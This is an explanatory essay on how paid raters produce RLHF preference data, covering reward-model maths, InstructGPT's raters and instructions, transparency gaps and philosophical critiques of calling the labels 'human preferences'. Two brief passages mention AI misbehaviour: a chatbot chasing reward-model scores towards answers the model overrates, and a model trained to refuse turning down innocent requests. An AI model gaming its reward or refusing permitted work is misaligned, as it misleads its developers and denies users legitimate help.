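# Paid Raters and "Human Preferences": Whose Judgments Preference Data Records

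## How paid comparisons train a chatbot

In preference annotation, paid workers called raters compare two or more outputs of an AI model and mark which is best. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build the models, use these comparisons to shape how chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains a second model to predict which answers raters will pick, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. Raters seldom work for the developer directly. A vendor, such as an outsourcing firm or an online platform, recruits, pays and checks them. Many live in Kenya, the Philippines and other countries far from the developer's offices. They are part of a larger group called data workers, who produce, label or check data for machine learning.

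Technical papers and company announcements commonly call the resulting data "human preferences". Critics of the industry's labour practices question the name because raters follow written instructions, vendors check their work for compliance, and raters who depart from the expected answers can lose access to the job. These critics argue that the labels mostly reproduce the judgments of the company that paid for them. Others reply that instructions can't settle every case, so raters still have to use their own judgment, and that developers need a common standard to keep different raters' labels consistent. Chalkidis (2025) partly agrees with both sides in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, writing that raters have substantial discretion but that developers' guidelines and onboarding heavily "groom" how they use it.

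### One prompt, two answers

A chatbot starts out as a language model that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At this stage it writes fluently but often ignores what the user asked for, so the developer first trains it on example answers written by people. Comparisons come next because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

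Suppose a user types: "My landlord says he will keep my deposit because of a scratch on the floor. Is that allowed?" The model produces two answers. Answer A explains that the rules depend on where the user lives, that many places do not let landlords charge for ordinary wear, and that the user can ask for an itemised list of deductions. Answer B states flatly that the landlord is breaking the law and tells the user to withhold the last month's rent. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer receives the prompt, both answers and a record of which one the rater chose. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

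The developer collects many thousands of these choices and fits a reward model to them. This is a model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. A's lead is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that the rater picks A.

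Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and changes the model's parameters to reduce it. Suppose a rater chose A over B, but the reward model at first scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.5. The model then assigns the rater's choice a probability of 45%, for a loss of 0.80. If training moves the scores to 1.4 and 0.4, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

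A high score r therefore means that a rater like those in the data, working under similar instructions, would probably pick this answer over most others to the same prompt. The score has no unit and no natural zero, and adding ten to every answer's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. The formula has no term for truth, the user's interests or the rater's reasons. The score also cannot distinguish a question on which every rater leans mildly towards A from one on which seven in ten are certain of A and the other three are certain of B.

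In the last step the raters drop out. The chatbot receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that the quantity the chatbot learns to maximise is

r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π(answer) is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the answer, π₀(answer) is the probability it gave before this step, and β is a small weight. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to where it started, since a chatbot free to chase the score would drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. After enough rounds, a tenant with a different problem, whose question no rater has ever read, gets a reply that resembles A more than B.

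Some developers have since dropped the separate reward model. Chalkidis finds that Meta trained Llama 3 and Alibaba trained Qwen 2 with Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons. This method needs the same kind of data, so it raises the same question of whose judgments the data records.

### Developer, vendor, rater

Lambert describes how a developer buys comparisons. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on instructions, which tend to be intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then assigns raters and delivers labels in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks to review the labels and narrow down what it wants, and it expects to discard a larger share of these early batches because of poor quality. The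 labels used in training therefore come disproportionately from the period after the developer has corrected the process. This is ordinary quality control, but it means that the developer's judgment enters the data through both the instructions and the decision about which batches to keep.

The chain affects what outsiders can learn as well. Vendors' default terms, Lambert writes, often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

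*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the interface that OpenAI's raters used for InstructGPT, an early set of models trained by RLHF. The screen showed the user's request on the left and one model output on the right. The rater scored the output from 1 to 7, then answered yes-or-no questions, including whether it failed to follow the request, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. After rating every output, the rater ranked them from best to worst on a second page. The interface also had a button for skipping the item and a running clock.

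In Anthropic's early interface, raters held a conversation with the model, chose between two replies at each turn, and marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. Labs discard most of this detail before training. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a win or loss, and OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties and then dropped the tied pairs. Lambert adds that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the interface affect what people choose.

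OpenAI's raters mostly worked from requests that the company's customers had typed, without the customer present and without seeing where the answer would end up. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could read a request differently from how the user meant it. The raters' choices were therefore partly guesses about what someone else would want, even before they applied any instructions.

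### Who labelled InstructGPT

InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's paid API in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. It is old by the standards of the field, but few developers have described their raters in as much detail as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor, choosing them partly by a screening test. The researchers kept the group small so that they could stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time. These raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the training set's 33,000 or so prompts produced roughly ten times as many comparisons. Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 rounds, and in each one a reward model trained on these comparisons scored a new answer without a rater's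 involvement.

Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. Pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have disagreed on roughly one comparison in four. With only one label per comparison, nobody can tell which ones raters would have disagreed on.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen raters answered their voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. About three quarters of these were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the answers on nationality, or four people each, and Americans made up 17%. Ten of the 19 described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Chalkidis gives that last figure as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia, but the survey did not ask where raters lived. The survey is thin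 evidence of whose views the InstructGPT data record, because half the group did not reply and a single person moves these percentages by about five points.

Late in their paper, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues note that the literature often speaks of "human preferences" or "human values". They write that their own models reflect something narrower, the preferences of a set of raters, which were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them, and by the fact that the raters received them as part of a paid job. They add that they were also aligning the models to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, since their requests supplied most of the prompts. Those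 customers were not representative of people in general, because OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of the models, gives a shorter version. It names the raters and "us researchers" as the sources of the preferences, and adds that the researchers also guided the raters through informal conversations and direct feedback on specific examples. Yet both documents also describe RLHF as using "human preferences" as a reward signal, a broader phrase for the same labels.

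This concession deserves weight because it comes from the developer, which had little to gain by making its data sound parochial. But Ouyang and colleagues listed influences without measuring them, and they say the exact effect of different instructions on the labels needs more study. Their description would fit a dataset in which the researchers settled a few borderline cases as well as one in which they effectively dictated the ranking. They also report a result that points away from dictation. Raters who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the original group.

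### Rater workforces in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since disclosed much less about their raters. Chalkidis finds that nearly all the public detail about raters dates from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about how the company hires or selects raters. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers. Meta disclosed that it had collected some 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were. Some of the newest documents leave it unclear whether the training uses human comparisons at all.

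Chalkidis calls this silence "labor obfuscation", but also offers less critical explanations: developers now write mainly about reasoning and other new capabilities, may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and increasingly use models to generate feedback. Lambert also reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

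*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items, twelve of which concern how the developer acquired its data. Three of those twelve cover data that people made specifically for model development: its main sources, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average developer satisfied 31% of the twelve. Google and Meta each satisfied 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, or one item, so OpenAI met at most one of the three about human labour. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the twelve. IBM met all of them, which is strong evidence that such disclosure is possible. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the same exercise, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the mean score across all 100 items fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. Part of that fall reflects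 stricter questions.

Most of what the public knows about these workers comes from journalists, unions and the workers themselves. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports that underpaid Kenyans still do much of the labour behind AI training and content moderation, and that some have organised as the Data Labelers Association. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers investigate their own workplaces, has published reports by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) describes the work as essential to most AI products and largely precarious.

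The workforce extends beyond poorer countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers data workers in the United States, and low wages feature prominently there too. Some of the work pays better. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees doing this work. On 4 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs, which publishes *The AI Training Rate Card*, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the typical advertised rate for specialists in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

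These accounts show that the workforce is varied, but not how many workers of each kind there are. Most of them group raters who compare chatbot answers with other data workers, such as content moderators and people who label pedestrians for self-driving cars. The number of advertisements on a job board doesn't show how many people do the work. For a typical chatbot released in 2026, nobody outside the developer and its vendors can say how many comparisons came from contractors in Nairobi and how many from unemployed lawyers in Ohio, or what instructions either group received.

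The rater who picked answer A for the tenant may have found A more useful. Or the rater may have liked B's confidence but followed instructions that put caution above decisiveness, or picked A because a reviewer would have marked B as an error. In each case, the developer receives the same record and the reward model learns the same thing from it. Does "human preferences" accurately describe such data?

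## What a rater's choice can record

A user writes to a chatbot: "I've had a headache for three days. Should I worry?" The model produces two answers. The blunt one is that this is almost certainly a tension headache, which ibuprofen and water will settle. The cautious one lists common causes, without guessing which one the user has, and symptoms that need a doctor the same day, such as fever with a stiff neck. A rater picks the cautious answer.

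What a developer learns from a rater's choice depends on the job the rater was doing. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Each gives the developer a different reason to care what the rater picked. Each also needs its own way of hiring, instructing and auditing raters, which gives anyone judging a dataset something to check.

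### Extension, evidence and authority

In extension, the rater applies the developer's judgment to a case the developer has no time to look at. For example, she picks the cautious answer because she thinks the company's researchers would. If the researchers later read both answers and disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her label, since its only purpose was to match their view.

A rater gives evidence when she tells the developer something it does not already know. This can be a fact, as when a former nurse picks the cautious answer because the blunt one leaves out warning signs. It can also be what a community thinks, as when someone picks the cautious answer because most people around her would find it reckless to dismiss a three-day headache. Either way, a developer that had favoured the blunt answer now has a reason to reconsider, and Coyne holds that ignoring the label would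 be irrational. Raters need knowledge or training to supply facts, but to supply the community's view they need either a good sense of what others think or just a place in a representative sample.

When a choice is treated as authority, it counts because of who the raters are. Unlike evidence, which gives the developer a reason to believe something, authority gives it a reason to act, much as a vote binds people who still think the majority was wrong. Coyne does not think a lone rater has this authority, but he suggests that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by them. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

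Paid raters could have authority even though the developer hires them, writes their questions and can dismiss them. Coyne points out that governments also set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But the developer would likewise have to avoid interfering once the raters had begun work, which is a demanding condition.

The table gives Coyne's account of what each role implies for the design of the work, with sample wordings from his paper.

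| Role | Whom to select | Wording that suits the role | How to check the labels | How to combine several raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the developer's judgments; drop those who diverge too far | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold questions; agreement between raters | One winning answer is usually enough; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between raters | One winning answer is usually enough |
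| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people good at sensing those views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

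An agreement rate means different things in different rows. Suppose that 60% of a population finds a joke offensive. Two people drawn at random will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a perfect survey would have an agreement rate of 52%. A vendor that replaced raters until the rate reached 90% would remove most of the disagreement the survey was meant to measure.

Agreement is a better sign of quality on questions of fact, where the majority's answer is often more reliable than any single rater's. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of being right about a drug dose, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on voting, and it explains why keeping only the winning answer to a factual question loses little. Doing the same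 in the survey about the joke would discard the opinion of 40% of the population.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two headache answers and 60 pick the cautious one. If their job was extension, at least 40 of them made a mistake or the instructions were unclear, and the developer may decide that the 60 were wrong. If their job was to supply medical evidence, 60 is a weak majority, and the developer should find out whether the nurses were among the other 40. If their job was to provide evidence about the community, the finding is that 60% chose the cautious answer. If they were voting under majority rule, the cautious answer won, as it would have with 51 votes. A reward model fitted to these 100 labels scores the cautious answer about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40, whichever job the raters were doing.

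Raters' roles also affect whether the common complaint that they are unrepresentative is fair. Coyne argues that it is misplaced if their role is extension, because a developer that wants raters to reproduce its own judgments would be expected to favour people who resemble its staff. InstructGPT's raters lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, which would then be no defect, provided they copied the researchers well. The same geographic concentration would be a serious defect in a dataset presented as the public's view.

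Coyne thinks the role a developer should choose depends on the kind of question. He recommends evidence about facts for questions that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a chatbot has a medication dose right. For questions that depend on what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song, he recommends evidence about the community's views. He would leave tone largely to the developer, partly because the product belongs to the developer. He recommends authority for politically contested matters, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election.

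A single click on the "better" answer mixes these questions together. Even helpfulness divides into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Coyne proposes that developers label each quality separately, under the role that suits it. He acknowledges that his proposal does not settle how much each quality should count toward the final score. The headache answers present this difficulty, because their medical content is a matter of fact but how much worry a chatbot should cause in order to catch a rare illness is not.

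### Coyne's reading of the landmark papers

Coyne sorts the best-known papers on RLHF and related methods mostly by the reasons researchers gave for their designs. He reads the early OpenAI work as extension. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), whose paper has "Human Preferences" in its title, explained the task to raters with instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained a model to summarise text, wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments) that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments". Coyne also counts InstructGPT as extension, citing its researchers' remark about "our preferences" and their screening of applicants partly for agreement with the researchers.

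His main example is Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, in which Bai and colleagues mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The researchers chose raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They banned a few people who produced very poor work, but did not filter raters by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller dataset that they had checked more closely.

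This classification is plausible but less secure than the one for OpenAI. In the same passage, Bai and colleagues say that their goal was to evaluate training techniques, and any reasonably consistent labels would have served that purpose, even if they weren't good evidence of anything. The researchers also discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel, which Coyne counts as a minor inconsistency because it mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters' own.

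At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether an answer had broken a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne counts these judgments as evidence too, because he takes rule-breaking to be an objective matter that raters can detect. They could as easily be read as recording the researchers' judgment. The researchers had chosen the rules, so a rater who applied one was also applying their decision about what to forbid to a new case.

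Coyne cites two methods as support. The first is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for systems that detect toxic comments. It models each rater in the dataset separately, and whoever deploys the system then decides which groups make up the "jury" and in what proportion. Gordon and colleagues defend this by arguing that no classifier can satisfy every user, so somebody has to choose whose view prevails. The second, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), is a training method that prioritizes the groups for which the model does worst.

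Neither paper describes how a company trained a commercial chatbot. In jury learning, the person who deploys the system appoints the jury and so keeps much of the authority. Coyne's sample is small, and most of the papers about developers' own raters date from 2022 or earlier. Some of the papers he surveyed, including the one that introduced Direct Preference Optimization, fit any of the roles because they take preference data for granted. Still, the clearest cases of extension come from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, while those of authority are research methods.

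### Which roles one dataset can combine

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Raters with authority bind the developer because they represent the public, independently of what the developer wants. A developer removes that independence when it selects raters because they agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they depart from the expected answer, so it cannot then present their labels as the public's decision.

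Extension and evidence also usually conflict. Whether a company regards something as harmful and whether it is in fact harmful are separate questions, and raters who try to answer both at once will answer neither reliably. But Coyne allows an exception when a developer has no opinion about the headache answers beyond wanting the chatbot to do what most people would think sensible. A rater who wants to serve that developer faithfully has to report the community's view, because that is what the developer wants the chatbot to follow.

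In this exception, the developer should select raters for their knowledge of the community rather than their understanding of the company. This does not give the raters authority, because they are informants and the developer still decides whether to act on what they report.

Any developer can claim this aim, so it helps to look at how the researchers treat a label they dislike. Overruling it because a larger survey gave them better evidence of what the community thinks is consistent with the exception. But if they overrule it because they themselves find the blunt answer better, the job is plain extension, and publicly describing it as anything else is what Coyne calls misattribution.

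Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. People could have similar reasons to accept a representative panel's decision about how cautious a chatbot should be, although a panel member might feel some tension between looking for the right answer and speaking for the people she represents.

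### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Some years earlier, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) drew a related distinction between two ways of labelling data for tasks such as spotting hate speech, where people can reasonably disagree about the right label. In prescriptive annotation, raters all apply one belief, which the dataset's creators set out in guidelines. In descriptive annotation, each rater records their own belief, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey.

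An engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues regard neither kind as better in itself. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the resulting labels neither apply one belief consistently nor show a range of beliefs that anyone could interpret.

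When raters disagree in prescriptive annotation, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the dataset's creators should find out which. In descriptive annotation, raters may disagree because their beliefs differ, which is what the creators wanted to record, or because someone made a mistake. It is hard to tell which from the labels alone.

Röttger and colleagues sort labels by whose belief they contain, while Coyne sorts them by the reason they give the developer. The two schemes mostly match. Extension needs prescriptive annotation. A survey of a community's views is normally descriptive, and a panel with authority also has to give its own views. Expert evidence is harder to place. A pharmacist who checks a dose gives her own belief, as in descriptive annotation, but if a colleague disagrees, one of them has probably made an error, as in prescriptive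 annotation.

In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines state the belief that raters are to apply, so outsiders can read it, dispute it and hold someone responsible for it. Critics of the industry tend to overlook this advantage, but it depends on the guidelines being published. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that people outside the lab normally never see the instructions.

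In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement among raters, but the researchers expect any guidelines to have gaps, where raters can only use their own judgment. Every prescriptive dataset therefore contains some of the raters' own views. How much is an empirical question that a developer cannot settle by stating which kind of annotation it intended.

### Choosing and preferring

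In everyday speech, a preference is an attitude. Someone can prefer autumn to spring without ever choosing between them, and a guest can finish a dish she dislikes because her host cooked it. One tradition in economics, the theory of revealed preference, instead defines preference by choice, so a person who takes x and leaves y has "revealed" a preference for x.

The economist Amartya Sen criticised this definition in *Rational Fools* (1977). Under it, a person's utility is a number that is higher for whatever she chose, so everyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a militant acting for her class. Sen objected that this result follows from the definition and that we learn nothing about people from it. The theory is circular because it explains behaviour by preferences that it defines by behaviour. It still has some content, since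 a person would contradict it by picking x over y today and y over x tomorrow without a change in her tastes.

Sen thinks the approach assumes too little, because we can learn what someone prefers, in the usual sense of the word, from sources other than their choices. He thinks it also assumes too much, because a choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

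A reward model's score is the kind of number Sen describes. The problem is worse for RLHF because revealed preference theory concerns one person at a time, while a reward model typically pools many raters' choices and fits them as if one person had made them all.

Later in the essay, in a passage that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes, Sen distinguishes two kinds of concern for others. If knowing about someone's torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because your own welfare has suffered. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

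A conscientious rater may choose the cautious answer about her headache even though she would rather have the blunt one, because she has agreed to apply the company's standard and thinks she ought to do the job properly. Another rater may choose it only because a reviewer would mark the blunt answer as an error. He has no such commitment, and his choice may be entirely self-interested, but his interest is in keeping the work. His choice reveals a preference for submitting the label the reviewer expects, which is compatible with any opinion about headaches.

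The difficulty can be put in a line of algebra. Let o be how much more the rater likes the cautious answer than the blunt one, and let s be how much better the cautious answer fits the instructions. Suppose she marks the cautious answer whenever

a·o + b·s > 0

where a and b are the weights she gives to her own taste and to the standard. If she mildly prefers the blunt answer (o = −1), the instructions clearly favour caution (s = 2) and the weights are equal, the sum is positive and she marks the answer that she likes less. If both o and s are positive, she marks the cautious answer whatever the weights are. Only pairs on which taste and standard pull in opposite directions can show how much each one counts, and the developer has usually recorded nothing about the rater's taste.

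Twenty years later, Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that what people prefer can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. This applies to people who choose on someone else's behalf. A trustee who keeps her own savings in shares may buy government bonds for a client, and that purchase doesn't show that she is cautious with her own money. InstructGPT's raters were in a similar position because they judged answers to requests that customers had typed.

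He adds that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. Anthropic's eight-point scale had no midpoint, as Lambert points out, so a rater who could not decide between two replies still had to lean towards one.

Raters may still like most of the answers they pick. In many pairs one answer is wrong, garbled or rude, and the rater's taste, the company's policy and the user's interest all favour the other. The argument about what a choice is evidence for matters most on pairs like the headache answers, where reasonable people would disagree.

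### Replies to the argument

Engineers can reply that they never meant that much by "preference". Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues give a typical formal definition in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). A rater's preference function takes a prompt and two answers and returns 1 or −1 depending on which answer she favours, or 0 if she favours neither. For people, these values come straight from the dataset. Buyl and colleagues define the same function for reward models and for language models that act as judges, so that they can compare all three. In this sense, having a preference doesn't imply wanting anything.

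Defining a preference as the option someone picked describes the equations correctly, and the word isn't misleading in a proof or a line of code. But this defence works only while the word has only this narrow meaning. "Trained on human preferences" then means "trained on options that people picked", which would be equally true if the raters had followed a rulebook they all disagreed with. It doesn't support the further claim that the chatbot does what people want.

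Preferences in the thin sense do not have the guarantees of utility theory either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent choices that meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lambert concludes that essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF. Transitivity fails, for example, if every rater picks answer A over B for its clarity, B over C for its tone, and C over A for its detail. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for the three answers are then equal, so the reward model predicts a 50% split on every pair, even though no rater hesitated over any of them.

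Another reply is that critics hold the data to a standard no data could meet, because every way of asking for a preference affects the answer. Lambert writes that preferences depend on context and framing, and can drift during and after labelling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct their answers on the spot or give answers without holding an opinion. On this view, written instructions are one influence among many.

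Instructions can have two distinct effects. Some wordings influence how a rater reports her own view, while others change what she is being asked about. "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which best fits company policy?" can have different true answers for the same rater at the same moment, so the second is a different question rather than a distorted version of the first.

One way to tell a rater's preference from her judgment about a policy is to ask who could show her to be wrong. If she says she would rather receive the blunt answer, a researcher may suspect that she misread it, but he cannot tell her what she would rather receive. If she says the blunt answer fits the policy, he can check the policy and correct her if she is wrong. So when a developer or vendor marks raters' choices right or wrong against its own answers, the labels do not record what the raters wanted, whatever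 the wording of the question.

Many real instructions fall in between. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own sense of those words or the community's. He expects raters to resolve this differently, and thinks this may partly explain why they so often disagree. The wording of such instructions shows little about which standard the raters applied, and how the vendor checked their work is a better guide.

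The reply about framing also creates a problem for those who make it. If people's answers shift with each wording, then "preferences" is a doubtful name even for purely descriptive data, which the name fits best.

The strongest objection is that workers often come to hold the standards of their job. A rater who has read several thousand medical answers may start to find confident guesses irritating, and may want cautious answers about her own headaches too. Her choice then both follows the instructions and expresses what she wants. Some philosophers have made a more general version of this objection to Sen, arguing that on his account, acting from commitment would mean adopting other people's goals. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) defends Sen by denying that his account has this implausible result. The raters' case seems to support this defence, since someone can carefully apply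 a company's rule all day and still want blunt answers for herself.

Some raters surely do become convinced, which is consistent with Sen's argument. Others may be only partly convinced. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman for the idea that people have preferences about their preferences, and a rater might notice that caution has become a habit and wish it had not. Even a fully convinced rater got her view from the job's training, so she is a poor guide to what users without that training would choose.

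Her conviction may also make little difference to the data. If the developer reverses its rule and asks for blunt answers, the rater who believed in caution and the colleague who merely applied the rule will both start to pick blunt answers, or they will fail the next check. When instructions are clear and enforced, the labels follow them whatever the raters think. But when the instructions don't cover an item, a convinced rater falls back on what she has come to believe. Because she learned that standard at work, her labels can reflect the developer's judgment even on those items.

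## Writing the instructions

Raters usually first encounter a developer's judgment in written instructions. People outside the company seldom get to read these, but OpenAI published much of what it gave InstructGPT's raters, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* cites those instructions as a popular example. OpenAI's researchers kept revising them during the project, as they found confusing or inconsistent passages and better understood what they wanted to measure. The version that Ouyang and colleagues print is the one raters used in the final evaluation, when they judged the outputs of finished models. The raters had labelled the training data under instructions that differed in important ways.

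### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI asked raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and it defined each term. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Most of the examples of helpfulness concern interpreting requests sensibly. The model should answer the question the user meant to ask, and it shouldn't assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. It can make things up freely in an email to Socrates, but if a user wants a polite reply to an email, it shouldn't invent a prior engagement for them.

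A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. A summary, for instance, should use only what is in the original text. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise, and OpenAI ruled out "It's not totally clear" as a reply.

A harmless output doesn't hurt people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or the institutions that human wellbeing depends on. Abusive language, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity count as harmful. Sexual or violent content counts only if the user did not ask for it.

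Few raters would disagree with most of these instructions, and many would have marked down the same outputs without reading them. OpenAI's own judgment is easier to see in the rule for outputs that are better in one way and worse in another. In most cases, raters had to rank the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. They could rank the more helpful output higher only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside "high stakes" areas such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

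In the headache example, a rater who finds the blunt answer far more useful and only slightly riskier must still rank the cautious one first, because the question is medical. If the user had asked about a drooping houseplant, a rater who saw the same differences in usefulness and risk would have ranked the blunt answer first. OpenAI's researchers decided that the two cases should be treated differently.

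When outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the rater had to decide which was more likely to hurt the end user and rank it lower. If the task did not make this clear, the rater had to mark a tie.

For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help them with the task. This comes close to asking for a preference in the everyday sense, but OpenAI chose the setting. Someone who enjoys sarcasm from friends may not want it from a bank's help desk. The customer assistant also appears in one of the yes-or-no questions on the rating screen. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they had earlier asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would eventually use the text. Imagining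 a customer assistant gave all raters the same situation to consider.

The printed instructions end by telling raters that these trade-offs can be hard and that they should use their best judgment. Raters with a hard case could also ask the researchers in a shared chat room. The researchers' answers were part of the standard too, but nobody can recover them from the printed text.

Raters can evidently find instructions clear and still apply them differently. All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey agreed, 11 of them strongly, that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Yet pairs of raters disagreed on about 27% of comparisons.

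### Two orders of priority

OpenAI told raters labelling the training data to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the same project's final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

The researchers chose the first order because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not yet decided how to do that and left it for later work. Customers' products carry different levels of risk, so the right refusals for one might be wrong for another. A model that learned to refuse might also start turning down innocent requests.

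Suppose a restaurant owner asks for five glowing reviews to post under invented customers' names. One output supplies them, and the other declines but offers to write a note inviting real diners to leave reviews. A conscientious rater labelling training data would rank the fake reviews first because they are what the user wanted, but in the final evaluation she would rank the refusal first. Her opinion of fake reviews is the same both times, so in the previous section's notation, o is unchanged while s has changed sign.

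These instructions are strong evidence that the labels were meant to record OpenAI's priorities rather than the raters' own. If OpenAI had wanted to know how its raters personally weigh usefulness against honesty, it would have had no reason to specify the order, let alone reverse it. The researchers assumed that about 40 people would change their ranking of values on request, and they built both the training set and the test on that assumption.

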